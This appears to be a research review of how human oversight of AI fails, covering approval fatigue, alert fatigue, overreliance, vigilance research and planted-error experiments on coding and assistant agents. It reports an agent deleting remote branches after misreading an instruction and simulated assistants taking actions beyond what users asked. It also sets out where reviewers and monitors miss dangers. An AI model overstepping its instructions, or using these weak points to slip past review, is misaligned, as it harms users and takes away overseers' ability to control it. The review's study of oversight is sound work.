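# Measuring operator burden, alert fatigue and overreliance in AI oversight

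## What human oversight asks of people and how it fails

Human oversight of an AI system means assigning people to watch what the system does and step in when it is likely to cause harm. It is one of the most common AI safeguards. Some laws require it for high-risk systems, and many products rely on people to approve actions before the software carries them out, answer alerts, label content or report problems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and by that standard a person's presence is little evidence that oversight works. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the makers of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) leave oversight almost entirely to users and give them little of what they need to do it well.

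Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes code and runs commands on a software developer's machine. In manual mode, it pauses before many of these commands and shows a prompt, which the developer approves or refuses. Most commands are routine, but a few are dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work, from a remote copy of a project. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day and approve 97% of the prompts.

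The approval rate cannot show whether these approvals protect anyone. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer and a careless one may approve nearly the same share. To show protection, we would need to know how common dangerous commands are among the prompts (the base rate), what share of them the developer stops (the catch rate), and how often the developer refuses harmless ones (the false alarm rate). We would also need to know that a refusal prevents the damage and that the agent does not reach the same end by another route. An ordinary log records the developer's decision but not whether it was right.

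Anthropic measured the catch rate with a planted error, a known fault inserted into the work to see whether people notice it. In sessions with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. They may have had less reason to care because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Anthropic also published the figure in support of an automated check that it was about to make the default. Even with a generous allowance for both, a control that lets through about six in seven obvious dangers is weak. On several plans, the automated check has since replaced approval of each command, but it returns the decision to the user after repeated blocks, and Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

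### Three jobs

Reviewers approve actions or outputs. To judge a command, they must understand what it does, whether it fits the task and whether it is reversible, usually in the middle of other work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the permissions questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

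People who check an agent's outputs carefully may still approve its actions without close review. Code can be inspected later, but a command that exposes a password may leave no trace in it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Supervision can also be demanding even when agents reduce total workload. Half of the respondents both agreed that agents had reduced their workload and rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The activity rated most demanding was reading code that they had not written.

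Responding to alerts is different work, because the person is usually busy with something else when an alert arrives. An operator, the person who runs or supervises a system, may have to stop another task to find out why a monitor has flagged an agent's behaviour. Hospitals have long experience of this, since prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia and divided the response into noticing the alert, reading it, working out whether it matters for this patient, and acting. The doctors described failures at every step. They never saw some alerts, and they cancelled others unread because they recognised the title or colour. A review of wearable patient monitors, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring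 of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, found mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that had looked at alerting, notably on workload and interruption.

Labellers and moderators work further from the harm their mistakes can cause. A labeller tags content or rates a model's answers, and developers use the results to train models and the filters that screen them. A moderator decides whether a post or conversation breaks a policy. Both must apply someone else's rules consistently and quickly, and in many of these jobs the material includes violence, sexual abuse and self-harm. They also get poor feedback on their decisions. A developer who approves a bad command may find out within minutes, but a wrong label goes into a training set, and any damage appears months later in a product the labeller may never use.

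### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They describe four things that must be true of a person in any oversight job who can reliably do this.

The person needs causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects, for example with a working stop button on a factory robot. Sterz and colleagues use the term pseudo-options for options that lack this power, such as a broken button or raising objections in a workplace where nobody acts on them. Epistemic access means knowing enough, though not perfectly, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which action would prevent it. Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes keeping one's attention on the task. Somebody who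 oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles may lose it because the work is so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due.

An overseer is effective only if all four conditions hold, so a clear explanation of an AI's output cannot make up for a lack of authority to reject it. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible. If an organisation appoints an overseer who cannot see the problem or cannot stop it, that person is therefore ineffective and cannot fairly be blamed when things go wrong. Gaube and colleagues warn that this arrangement creates an illusion of control.

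The scheme is a conceptual analysis that doesn't specify how much knowledge or power is enough in a given setting, but it is useful for locating a failure. The developer with the coding agent has causal power, because her refusal stops the command. Her epistemic access is partial, since she sees the command but may not know everything it will affect. Her self-control is likely to fade with repetition. In Anthropic's test, people stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Her intentions are mixed, because she also wants the feature finished by Friday.

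### The human costs and what people mistake for them

Burden is the time, attention, effort and distress that a control demands of the people who carry it out. Every control imposes some burden, and a heavy one does not prove that the control has failed. Problems begin with overload, when the demands exceed what a person can give. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion as a threat to epistemic access and self-control, because an exhausted person takes in less and acts less deliberately. Time pressure can also reduce causal power, for example when a person has only a fraction of a second to override an output.

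Alert fatigue is a lasting fall in appropriate responses to alerts, caused by too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. Researchers often infer it from the override rate, the share of alerts that people dismiss or do not act on, but this inference is unreliable because an override can be the right response. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* concerns warnings about drugs that the patient's own record suggests are safe, which a doctor may be right to override. A high override rate may therefore reflect doctors responding well to bad alerts. However, justified overrides can become a habit, leading doctors to override alerts that matter.

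Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a working definition of alert fatigue. They propose measuring it as a significant and sustained drop in appropriate responses from an established baseline, and they distinguish it from misjudgement. In one study they discuss, warnings about drug interactions had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides overall. Doctors fatigued by the number of alerts would probably have dismissed all types at similar rates, so these doctors may instead have underestimated these warnings. Fewer, more specific alerts may help against fatigue, but they could do little against misjudgement and might remove warnings that somebody needed. For misjudgement, stating the danger more clearly would be the better remedy.

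Newton and colleagues object that alert fatigue is partly a state of mind, so behaviour alone cannot capture it. Some of the doctors in their study used the term for the effort of reading alerts properly. That effort matters, but when the doctor still responds correctly, it is better described as burden.

Overreliance is the acceptance of AI output that the person should have rejected. The tendency behind it, automation bias, is to let the machine's answer replace one's own search for information. Sterz and colleagues connect it with failures of access, self-control and intentions, but they also argue that it is rational for reviewers to turn their attention elsewhere when a system is nearly always right. If a reviewer accepts all 100 changes an agent proposes and only one is bad, whether it was reasonable to check so little depends on how much harm that change does and how much effort it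 would have taken to find. Neither can be determined from the number of acceptances.

Some light checking is sensible. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, such as a sandbox, where a mistake can do little damage. But good reasons do not seem to explain all light checking. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave their agents more freedom compensated with additional safeguards. Developers of safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than others did, for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from volunteers and do not show that any particular approval was wrong, but they make it hard to assume that people check less closely only where the stakes are low.

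A workaround is a way of getting the work done that avoids a control or satisfies it only in form. Telling an agent never to ask again about shell commands is a workaround if the developer does it to escape the prompts, but the same setting may be a sound decision inside a sandbox. A nurse with alarm fatigue still receives the alarm and may respond, whereas if a colleague has used a workaround and switched it off, as the review of wearable monitors reports in some cases, nobody on the ward has the information they need to act. The records may even look better afterward, because an alarm that never sounds adds nothing to the override rate.

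Moral injury is lasting distress from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. It differs from exhaustion, which comes from the amount of work and tends to ease with rest. A moderator who must leave up a threat because the policy permits it could suffer moral injury even in a week with little work. The distress is at first a sign that the person cares, but it is likely to weaken their intention to do the job well, because someone who comes to see the job as complicity has less reason to try.

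Incentives can weaken reviewers' intention to oversee AI well even when the reviewers are not distressed. Gaube and colleagues cite productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI output, and Sterz and colleagues note that reviewers who must file a report after each override may stop overriding.

Retaliation is punishment, such as dismissal or lost work, for reporting a problem or refusing an unsafe task. Sterz and colleagues list neither retaliation nor moral injury among their sixteen factors, but the four conditions extend to both. Retaliation destroys causal power most clearly after the event, when the person who objected has lost access to the system. A reviewer who is threatened with dismissal for pressing stop still has causal power in the strict sense, because Sterz and colleagues count an unattractive option as a real one. In practice her power is weak, because she could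 lose her livelihood by using it, and fear can have this effect even where no employer has yet punished anybody.

### Harm to people and evidence about the control

There are two reasons to measure these burdens, and they call for different measures. First, distress, exhaustion and lost livelihoods harm the people who do the work, which matters whether or not the control succeeds. Establishing such a harm requires a sound measure of how people are faring and some grounds for attributing their state to the job. Second, the same burdens may be evidence that the control is failing or soon will. Supporting that prediction requires a demonstrated link between the burden and a measure such as the catch rate.

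Burden on reviewers and failure of oversight can each occur without the other. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who read each request before deciding and who said, "This really is exhausting." Here the control may be working, but it wears out the reviewer. Many of the doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed did not feel fatigued by alerts they recognised at a glance and cancelled. The doctors more often mentioned risks to patients when they spoke of alerts they had missed or skimmed, and mentioned frustration and lost time when they spoke of alerts that took effort. A questionnaire about frustration would pick up the effort but could entirely miss the more dangerous failure, which is missing or skimming alerts.

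Wu and colleagues found that developers who rated supervision as more demanding also tended to report less satisfaction and more self-doubt. Some of these demands were also correlated with approving code they did not fully understand. The correlations were modest, and a survey taken at one time cannot show whether demanding supervision causes poor approvals or whether both result from a difficult project. A remedy can also reduce either strain or poor approvals while worsening the other. For example, requiring reviewers to explain their decisions may make them more attentive but also more stressed.

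Each kind of available evidence has limits. Experiments with planted errors measure how many errors people catch, but usually under artificial conditions. Records from live systems cover far more decisions but seldom show which were correct. Surveys and interviews can reveal motives and distress only as far as people notice and admit them. Accident investigations can reconstruct how a control failed, but only in cases that somebody chose to investigate. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues propose measuring overseers' knowledge, motivation and mental load, along with the speed and success of their interventions. They also propose comparing the AI system's performance with and without oversight. That comparison comes closest to answering the question about the developer's approvals, but it is hardest to run where the harm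 is rare or severe.

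## What theory and vigilance research predict

Signal detection theory deals with decisions about whether something is present when the evidence is imperfect, such as when radar operators look for submarines or developers judge whether a command is safe. Gaube and colleagues use it to describe the monitoring of AI systems, in which overseers collect cues until the evidence is strong enough to justify stepping in. The theory separates two reasons why a reviewer might let a danger through. She may be unable to tell it from harmless items, or she may want more evidence before she acts.

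### Discrimination and criterion

Suppose that every item gives the reviewer an impression of how dangerous it is. Dangerous items make a stronger impression on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap, so some harmless commands look worse than some harmful ones. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the strength of impression at which the reviewer starts to flag items, measured from the midpoint between the averages. Researchers calculate both from the catch rate, H, and the false alarm rate, F:

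d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. A reviewer with a positive c is reluctant to flag, and one with a negative c flags readily.

A reviewer who stops 90% of dangerous actions and 30% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about −0.4. Her colleague stops 60% of dangerous actions and 5% of harmless ones, which gives him a d′ of about 1.9 and a c of about 0.7. He tells dangerous from harmless actions at least as well as she does, but he catches far fewer dangerous ones because he requires more evidence before stopping an action. If she adopted his criterion and kept her own discrimination, she would stop about 58% of the dangerous actions and between 5% and 6% of the harmless ones.

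The difference matters because the remedies differ. Training, or a display that shows what a command will affect, may improve discrimination. If the colleague is reluctant to refuse because he must write a report each time, neither will help much, but dropping that requirement might.

The best criterion depends on how common danger is and what each kind of mistake costs. If p is the base rate, a reviewer who wants to minimise total harm should flag an item when the evidence favours danger by a ratio of at least

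β = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

and her criterion should then be c = ln(β) / d′. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and that a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm. For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.8, the best c is about 1.7. She would stop only 22% of the dangerous actions and 0.5% of the harmless ones. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful, the best c is close to zero, and she should stop 82% of the dangerous actions, at the price of refusing 18% of the harmless ones.

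A low catch rate can therefore result from a reasonable response to how rare dangers are. It can also occur because a reviewer considers a miss less serious than her employer does, perhaps because refusals delay her own work. An organisation that wants to stop nearly every danger with few refusals needs better discrimination between dangerous and safe cases, because changing the criterion alone cannot achieve both.

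### What the base rate does to a queue of alerts

Many controls use an automatic detector to select which actions a person reviews. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the detector flags 90% of the dangerous ones. The reviewer's workload then depends almost entirely on how often the detector flags harmless actions.

| | 5% false alarm rate | 0.5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
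| Dangerous actions flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Harmless actions flagged | about 500 | about 50 |
| Total alerts | about 509 | about 59 |
| Share of alerts that are real | under 2% | 15% |
| Review time at 30 seconds each | over 4 hours | half an hour |

Flagging all ten dangerous actions would hardly help the reviewer in the first column. Fewer than 2% of her alerts would be real even then, because harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1.

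The detector in the second column is better, with a d′ of about 3.9 against 2.9. A developer who has only the weaker detector can still shorten the queue by raising its threshold, but it will then miss more dangerous actions. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, it would flag about 64% of the dangerous actions, so the reviewer would see six or seven real dangers instead of nine. She would catch more of them overall only if the long queue lowers her catch rate by more than about 30% compared with the short one. Process industries limit alarm rates partly because they fear such a loss. These calculations cannot establish whether reviewers suffer it or how large it is.

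### Time on task

During the Second World War, British radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more German submarines as their watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his Clock Test, observers watched a clock hand move in steps for two hours and had to report the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter on the work of tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and in later experiments at least half of it came within the first 15 minutes.

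The decrement tends to be larger when items arrive quickly, and people do worse overall when they cannot predict when the next item will come. Detection improves when signals are more frequent or more conspicuous. Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement, whereas urging people to pay attention had no effect. This suggests that controls will work poorly if the main support they give reviewers is a reminder to be careful.

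*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces a dispute that began in 1963 over whether tired observers get worse at telling signals from noise, measured as d′, or adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. By the late 1970s most of the evidence favoured the stricter criterion. Raja Parasuraman found that d′ fell only when items came fast and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies reopened the dispute, because d′ fell in the great majority of the conditions.

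In 2016 Thomson and colleagues argued that much of this apparent loss was an artefact. In many vigilance tasks people make almost no false alarms, so when they become stricter, their catch rate falls but their false alarm rate barely can. If a reviewer makes no false alarms in either half of a session and her catch rate drops from 80% to 60%, her calculated d′ falls by about 0.6, even if she only began to require more evidence. Thomson and colleagues had people look for names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. For some participants they mixed in names of other creatures, which attracted more false alarms. When they compared responses to the targets with responses to these lures, the shift in criterion remained but the loss of discrimination disappeared.

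Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the literature. Klein and Feltmate agree, and consider it unwarranted to reject every finding of lost discrimination. They accept, though, that discrimination can appear to decline when it has not, either because false alarms are rare or because of lapses, periods when the observer stops attending altogether. In a 2021 experiment, McCarley and Yamani avoided this problem by varying signal strength, and found a loss of discrimination, a stricter criterion and more lapses. When other researchers applied the same method to a large earlier data set, they found lapses in place of the apparent loss of discrimination.

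Part of the criterion shift may be due to learning. Craig proposed in the 1970s that observers begin a session expecting too many signals and then adjust to the true rate. A developer who starts out wary of an agent and finds that prompt after prompt is harmless could make the same adjustment without being tired.

Evidence from real workplaces is more encouraging than the Clock Test. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed how 360 expert readers judged the mammograms of 1.07 million women in the English screening programme. The readers' cancer detection rate did not change over as many as 200 consecutive cases without a 20-minute break. The share of women they called back for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms, and their average time per case fell from 74 to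 55 seconds. Their criterion became stricter without a matching change in d′. In one arm of the trial that supplied the data, two readers examined the same batch in opposite orders and both called back fewer women as they went on, so a difference between early and late cases cannot explain the result.

A stricter criterion did little harm with these readers because they had started by calling back many women with minimal signs of disease. It might do more harm elsewhere. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists in which cancer detection fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%. They also describe an airport study in which X-ray screeners who could work for up to an hour caught as many simulated threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes.

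Half an hour is thus a poor general limit on useful attention. But the mammogram readers were experts who set their own pace and chose their own breaks. An operator who must answer a stream of alerts while doing something else controls neither, much like Mackworth's observers, so the mammography results do not rule out a vigilance decrement for her.

### Rare targets

People can miss a danger because it is rare, even at the start of a session. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained a tool, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. False alarms were too rare (0.03%) to estimate d′ well.

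A later experiment raised the possibility that people miss rare targets only because they answer too fast. After many pictures without a target, they get used to pressing "absent". People caught many of their own mistakes when they could correct their last answer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts that this habit explains the effect in some circumstances, but notes that trained radiologists and security officers show the effect too. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found it in airport screeners, in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested expert readers on the same cancers in two settings. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the readers missed 30% of them in clinical practice, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a test where it was common.

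Detection depends on how rare each kind of target is, as well as on how rare targets are overall. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* uses millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search luggage for banned items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who often refuses commands that install unknown software may still miss the first command that sends a password to a stranger.

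Researchers have usually attributed these misses to people using a stricter criterion for reporting a target and ending the search sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, propose that boredom causes many of them. They had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of 1,420 displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or about something else. People whose minds had wandered missed more targets, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. One model still showed a clear direct effect of rarity, and Dewis and colleagues conclude that both play a part. They randomly assigned people to rare or common targets but could not assign mind wandering, so a difficult display could have caused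 both the wandering and the miss.

*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts the usual response to rare targets, in which people become stricter and both hits and false alarms fall, with one in which people widen a category as clear examples of it become scarce. Widening seems more likely where the category is vague. For example, a moderator looking for threats might begin to count rudeness as threatening once real threats become uncommon. Labelling and moderation may therefore not follow the pattern seen in searches for a tool or a tumour.

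Adding more targets has had limited success in helping people find rare ones. Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the search task, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, and these bursts also increased false alarms. Later experiments that scattered known targets through the session had some success, but mainly with the kind of target people had practised on. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not raise the catch rate above what two readers achieved without them. Planted errors therefore seem more dependable for measuring reviewers' performance than for improving it.

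### Reliable machines and the people who watch them

Reviewers of AI output usually watch a system that is right most of the time. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability detected its failures much less often than those whose routine varied.

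This result came from comparing constant with varying reliability, and some of the constant routines had low reliability. It is therefore not direct evidence that reliable automation makes people complacent, though it is often read that way. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. The most direct lesson is that people with other work to do stop checking a machine whose behaviour seems consistent. This applies more to a developer who approves commands while writing code than to a full-time auditor.

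*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why this arrangement is unstable. It covers industrial plants and flight decks, where designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operator. The operator mostly watches, but must take over when something goes wrong. Skills fade without use, however, and an emergency calls for more skill than normal running. An operator who has only been watching also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled the process manually would arrive up to half an hour before a shift to form this picture.

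Citing the vigilance experiments, Bainbridge argued that nobody can watch for unlikely faults for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm must therefore do it, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Her deepest objection is that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator cannot check each decision as the computer makes it. The operator can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

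Bainbridge's argument about vigilance now looks too strong, given the results for mammogram readers and for participants who monitored well when they had no other task. The argument about competence holds only where checking the work is about as hard as doing it. A reviewer who couldn't write an agent's code may still see that a command deletes files outside the project. But when she must judge whether a long design is sound, she is in the position Bainbridge described, and the problem gets worse as agents improve and she practises less.

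Bainbridge also noted that more frequent faults would keep operators alert, but warned that operators would stop trusting the computer if designers made it fail more often for this purpose. She cited a study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. Planted errors could also reduce trust, though less severely, if reviewers mistake them for the system's own faults.

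*The ironies of human factors* (2025) builds on Bainbridge but questions her field's habit of treating variation in how people work as a liability. It argues that few of the field's usual solutions would work without that variation. This matters for measuring oversight, because a catch rate for known faults leaves out the occasions when a reviewer departs from the procedure and finds something nobody had thought to test for.

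### A reviewer with limited capacity

If attention is limited, sending a reviewer more items could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a model for coding agents, borrowing the tiring reviewer from earlier work. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the guard escalates the rest to a person. The person's reliability, meaning the chance that she stops a dangerous action, depends on how many items she has already reviewed:

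r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. Turan sets the slope s at 0.02 and the floor r_min at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every danger up to the 25th review, 60% of dangers at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onward.

A dangerous action can get through if the guard lets it run or if a tired reviewer approves it. Raising the escalation threshold causes more of the first kind of miss and fewer of the second. Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions at every threshold and found the escalation rate that let the least danger through.

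| Reviewer capacity (C) | Safest escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, the reviewer stops more dangerous actions when she sees only part of the stream. While her reliability is falling, each extra review lowers her chance of catching each later dangerous action by two percentage points. Escalating an action is worthwhile only if it is likely enough to be dangerous to outweigh that loss.

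Turan assumed the fatigue curve without fitting it to anyone's behaviour, and says that the result follows from this assumption. The reviewers who labelled risk were also simulated. Turan wrote the reference labels alone, then had a language model label the actions as three characters: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict follower of rules. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic character called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. This suggests that people would also disagree about risk, but it does not measure how much.

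The percentages in the table should not guide anyone's settings. The test set was weighted toward hard cases, and by Turan's labels, 83 of its 125 actions needed approval or should have been blocked. In the earlier example, with ten dangers among 10,000 actions, escalating 64% would mean 6,400 reviews. The model's reviewer also never recovers with rest, and the model does not account for the harmless actions she refuses. The mammogram readers kept finding cancers at the same rate through 200 cases, unlike the model's reviewer at any of the three capacities. The model still supports the claim that reviewing everything is a mistake if reliability falls steeply enough with load and the guard can at least roughly sort risky actions from safe ones.

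### Predictions for reviewers of AI

Reviewers should catch a smaller share of dangerous requests once volume exceeds what they can handle. Adding only harmless requests to a session is an imperfect test of this, because it also makes dangerous ones rarer. An experimenter can separate the effects of volume and rarity by keeping the ratio of harmless to dangerous requests constant as volume rises. If Turan's curve is roughly right, the share caught will hold steady up to some number of reviews and then drop. If it never drops, that would count against the model, at least over the range tested.

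When dangerous actions are rarer, reviewers should catch a smaller share of them, even if the total number of items stays the same. If this happens because reviewers require stronger evidence before refusing, they should also refuse fewer harmless actions. Inattention can produce the same pattern, because a developer who has stopped reading usually approves everything. Varying how obvious the dangers are would help distinguish the two explanations, since requiring stronger evidence mainly affects doubtful cases, while inattention also lets obvious dangers through. The low catch rate for clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's test fits inattention better, although testers who did not recognise the danger, or did not care about it, would produce the same rate.

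Time on task should matter most when items arrive quickly and the reviewer controls neither the pace nor the breaks. The catch rate in Anthropic's test fell over the session, as this predicts, but reviewers also saw more prompts as time passed, so either time or the number of prompts could explain the decline. An experimenter could separate the two by giving two groups the same number of prompts at different speeds. Telling reviewers the true base rate at the start would test Craig's explanation. If the decline comes mostly from reviewers learning that rate, their catch rate should start lower and fall less.

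Reviewers should find it harder to catch the next fault when a system has seemed reliable, especially if it has performed consistently for a long time and they have other work to do. Parasuraman and colleagues' results suggest that this effect will shrink or disappear for people who only review. An experiment on full-time reviewers could therefore falsely reassure a developer about approvals made in the middle of coding.

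The frequency of planted faults affects the results of all these tests. Even expert mammogram readers miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare, so a test that plants a fault in every second item is likely to overstate the share of real faults the same reviewers will stop when one action in a thousand is dangerous.

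## Experiments that plant errors in AI output

In ordinary work nobody knows for certain which items were faulty, so experimenters plant the errors. They mix faulty AI output with correct output and record which faults each person catches. They can then test whether the catch rate differs between groups that vary in one respect, such as the interface or the reliability of the AI.

### Overreliance and underreliance

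*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines underreliance as rejecting correct AI advice. The underreliance rate is the share of sound outputs that people reject, which is the same as the false alarm rate. The overreliance rate is the share of faulty outputs that they accept, so it falls as the catch rate rises. Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer can bring overreliance to zero by rejecting everything, or underreliance to zero by approving everything.

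Two experiments from the summer of 2026 show how much the share of correct output that people reject can change the interpretation of the share of errors they catch. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code stating something that must be true, in this case about the function's result. Half of the assertions were wrong. The programmers recognised 49% of the wrong ones but also rejected 26% of the correct ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34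 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and refused only 5.9% of the actions the task required.

The two catch rates are about ten points apart, but the difference in discrimination is much larger. The d′ calculated from the pooled figures is about 0.6 for the programmers and about 1.8 for Yan's participants. The programmers could barely tell correct output from incorrect output, so they needed a better way of checking. Yan's participants could tell the difference fairly well but were reluctant to reject the AI's output.

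Yan also tested a second group, who wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two times in three. Participants who reviewed each action individually approved only 40% of the unrequested ones. Yet the groups did not differ reliably in how much control they felt they had. Yan recruited some extra participants for the rules condition alone, so the full comparison is not purely randomised.

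The experimenter also has to decide what counts as an error. One of Yan's seven unrequested actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 88% of the participants asked to approve each action let it through. Many travellers would be glad of the call. It is an error only because the assigned task did not include it, so Yan separates whether the task authorised an action from whether the user would like it. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) were stricter in *EduPanel*. They altered some of the scores that an AI judge had given to teaching videos, then discarded 8 of their 34 alterations because the experts had reached no clear consensus or because nobody could have found the error from the video itself. The remaining errors are fair tests, but real AI output also contains errors that nobody can verify from the material at hand, and reviewers presumably do worse on those.

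Dong and colleagues measured separately whether experts doubted AI errors and whether they did anything about them. Twelve experts rated how much they agreed with each AI score and could then revise their own scores. The agreement ratings distinguished planted errors from sound scores moderately well. Given one of each, an expert would have rated the planted error lower about 77% of the time. For a safeguard, though, the revised score is the measure that matters, because doubt protects people only if it changes a decision.

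*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a finer measure of reliance, which requires a person to give her own answer before she sees the AI's. If her first answer was right and the AI's is wrong, keeping hers is correct self-reliance and switching to the AI's is overreliance. If hers was wrong and the AI's is right, switching is correct reliance on the AI and keeping hers is incorrect self-reliance. Researchers then calculate how often she kept her answer in the first situation and how often she switched in the second. Cases where her first answer matches the AI's can't be used to measure reliance. For example, if a radiologist overlooks a tumour before seeing that the AI also overlooked it, the AI did not cause her error.

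*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reviews coarser measures. "Switch fraction" is how often people change their answer to match the AI's, and "weight of advice" is how far they move toward it on a numerical scale. Both measure the AI's influence, but researchers must separate right advice from wrong to tell whether that influence was good. Committing to an answer first may also change how people treat the AI's answer, and designers have tried using this step to reduce overreliance. A study that records first judgements therefore may not describe people who see the AI's answer straight away.

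### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

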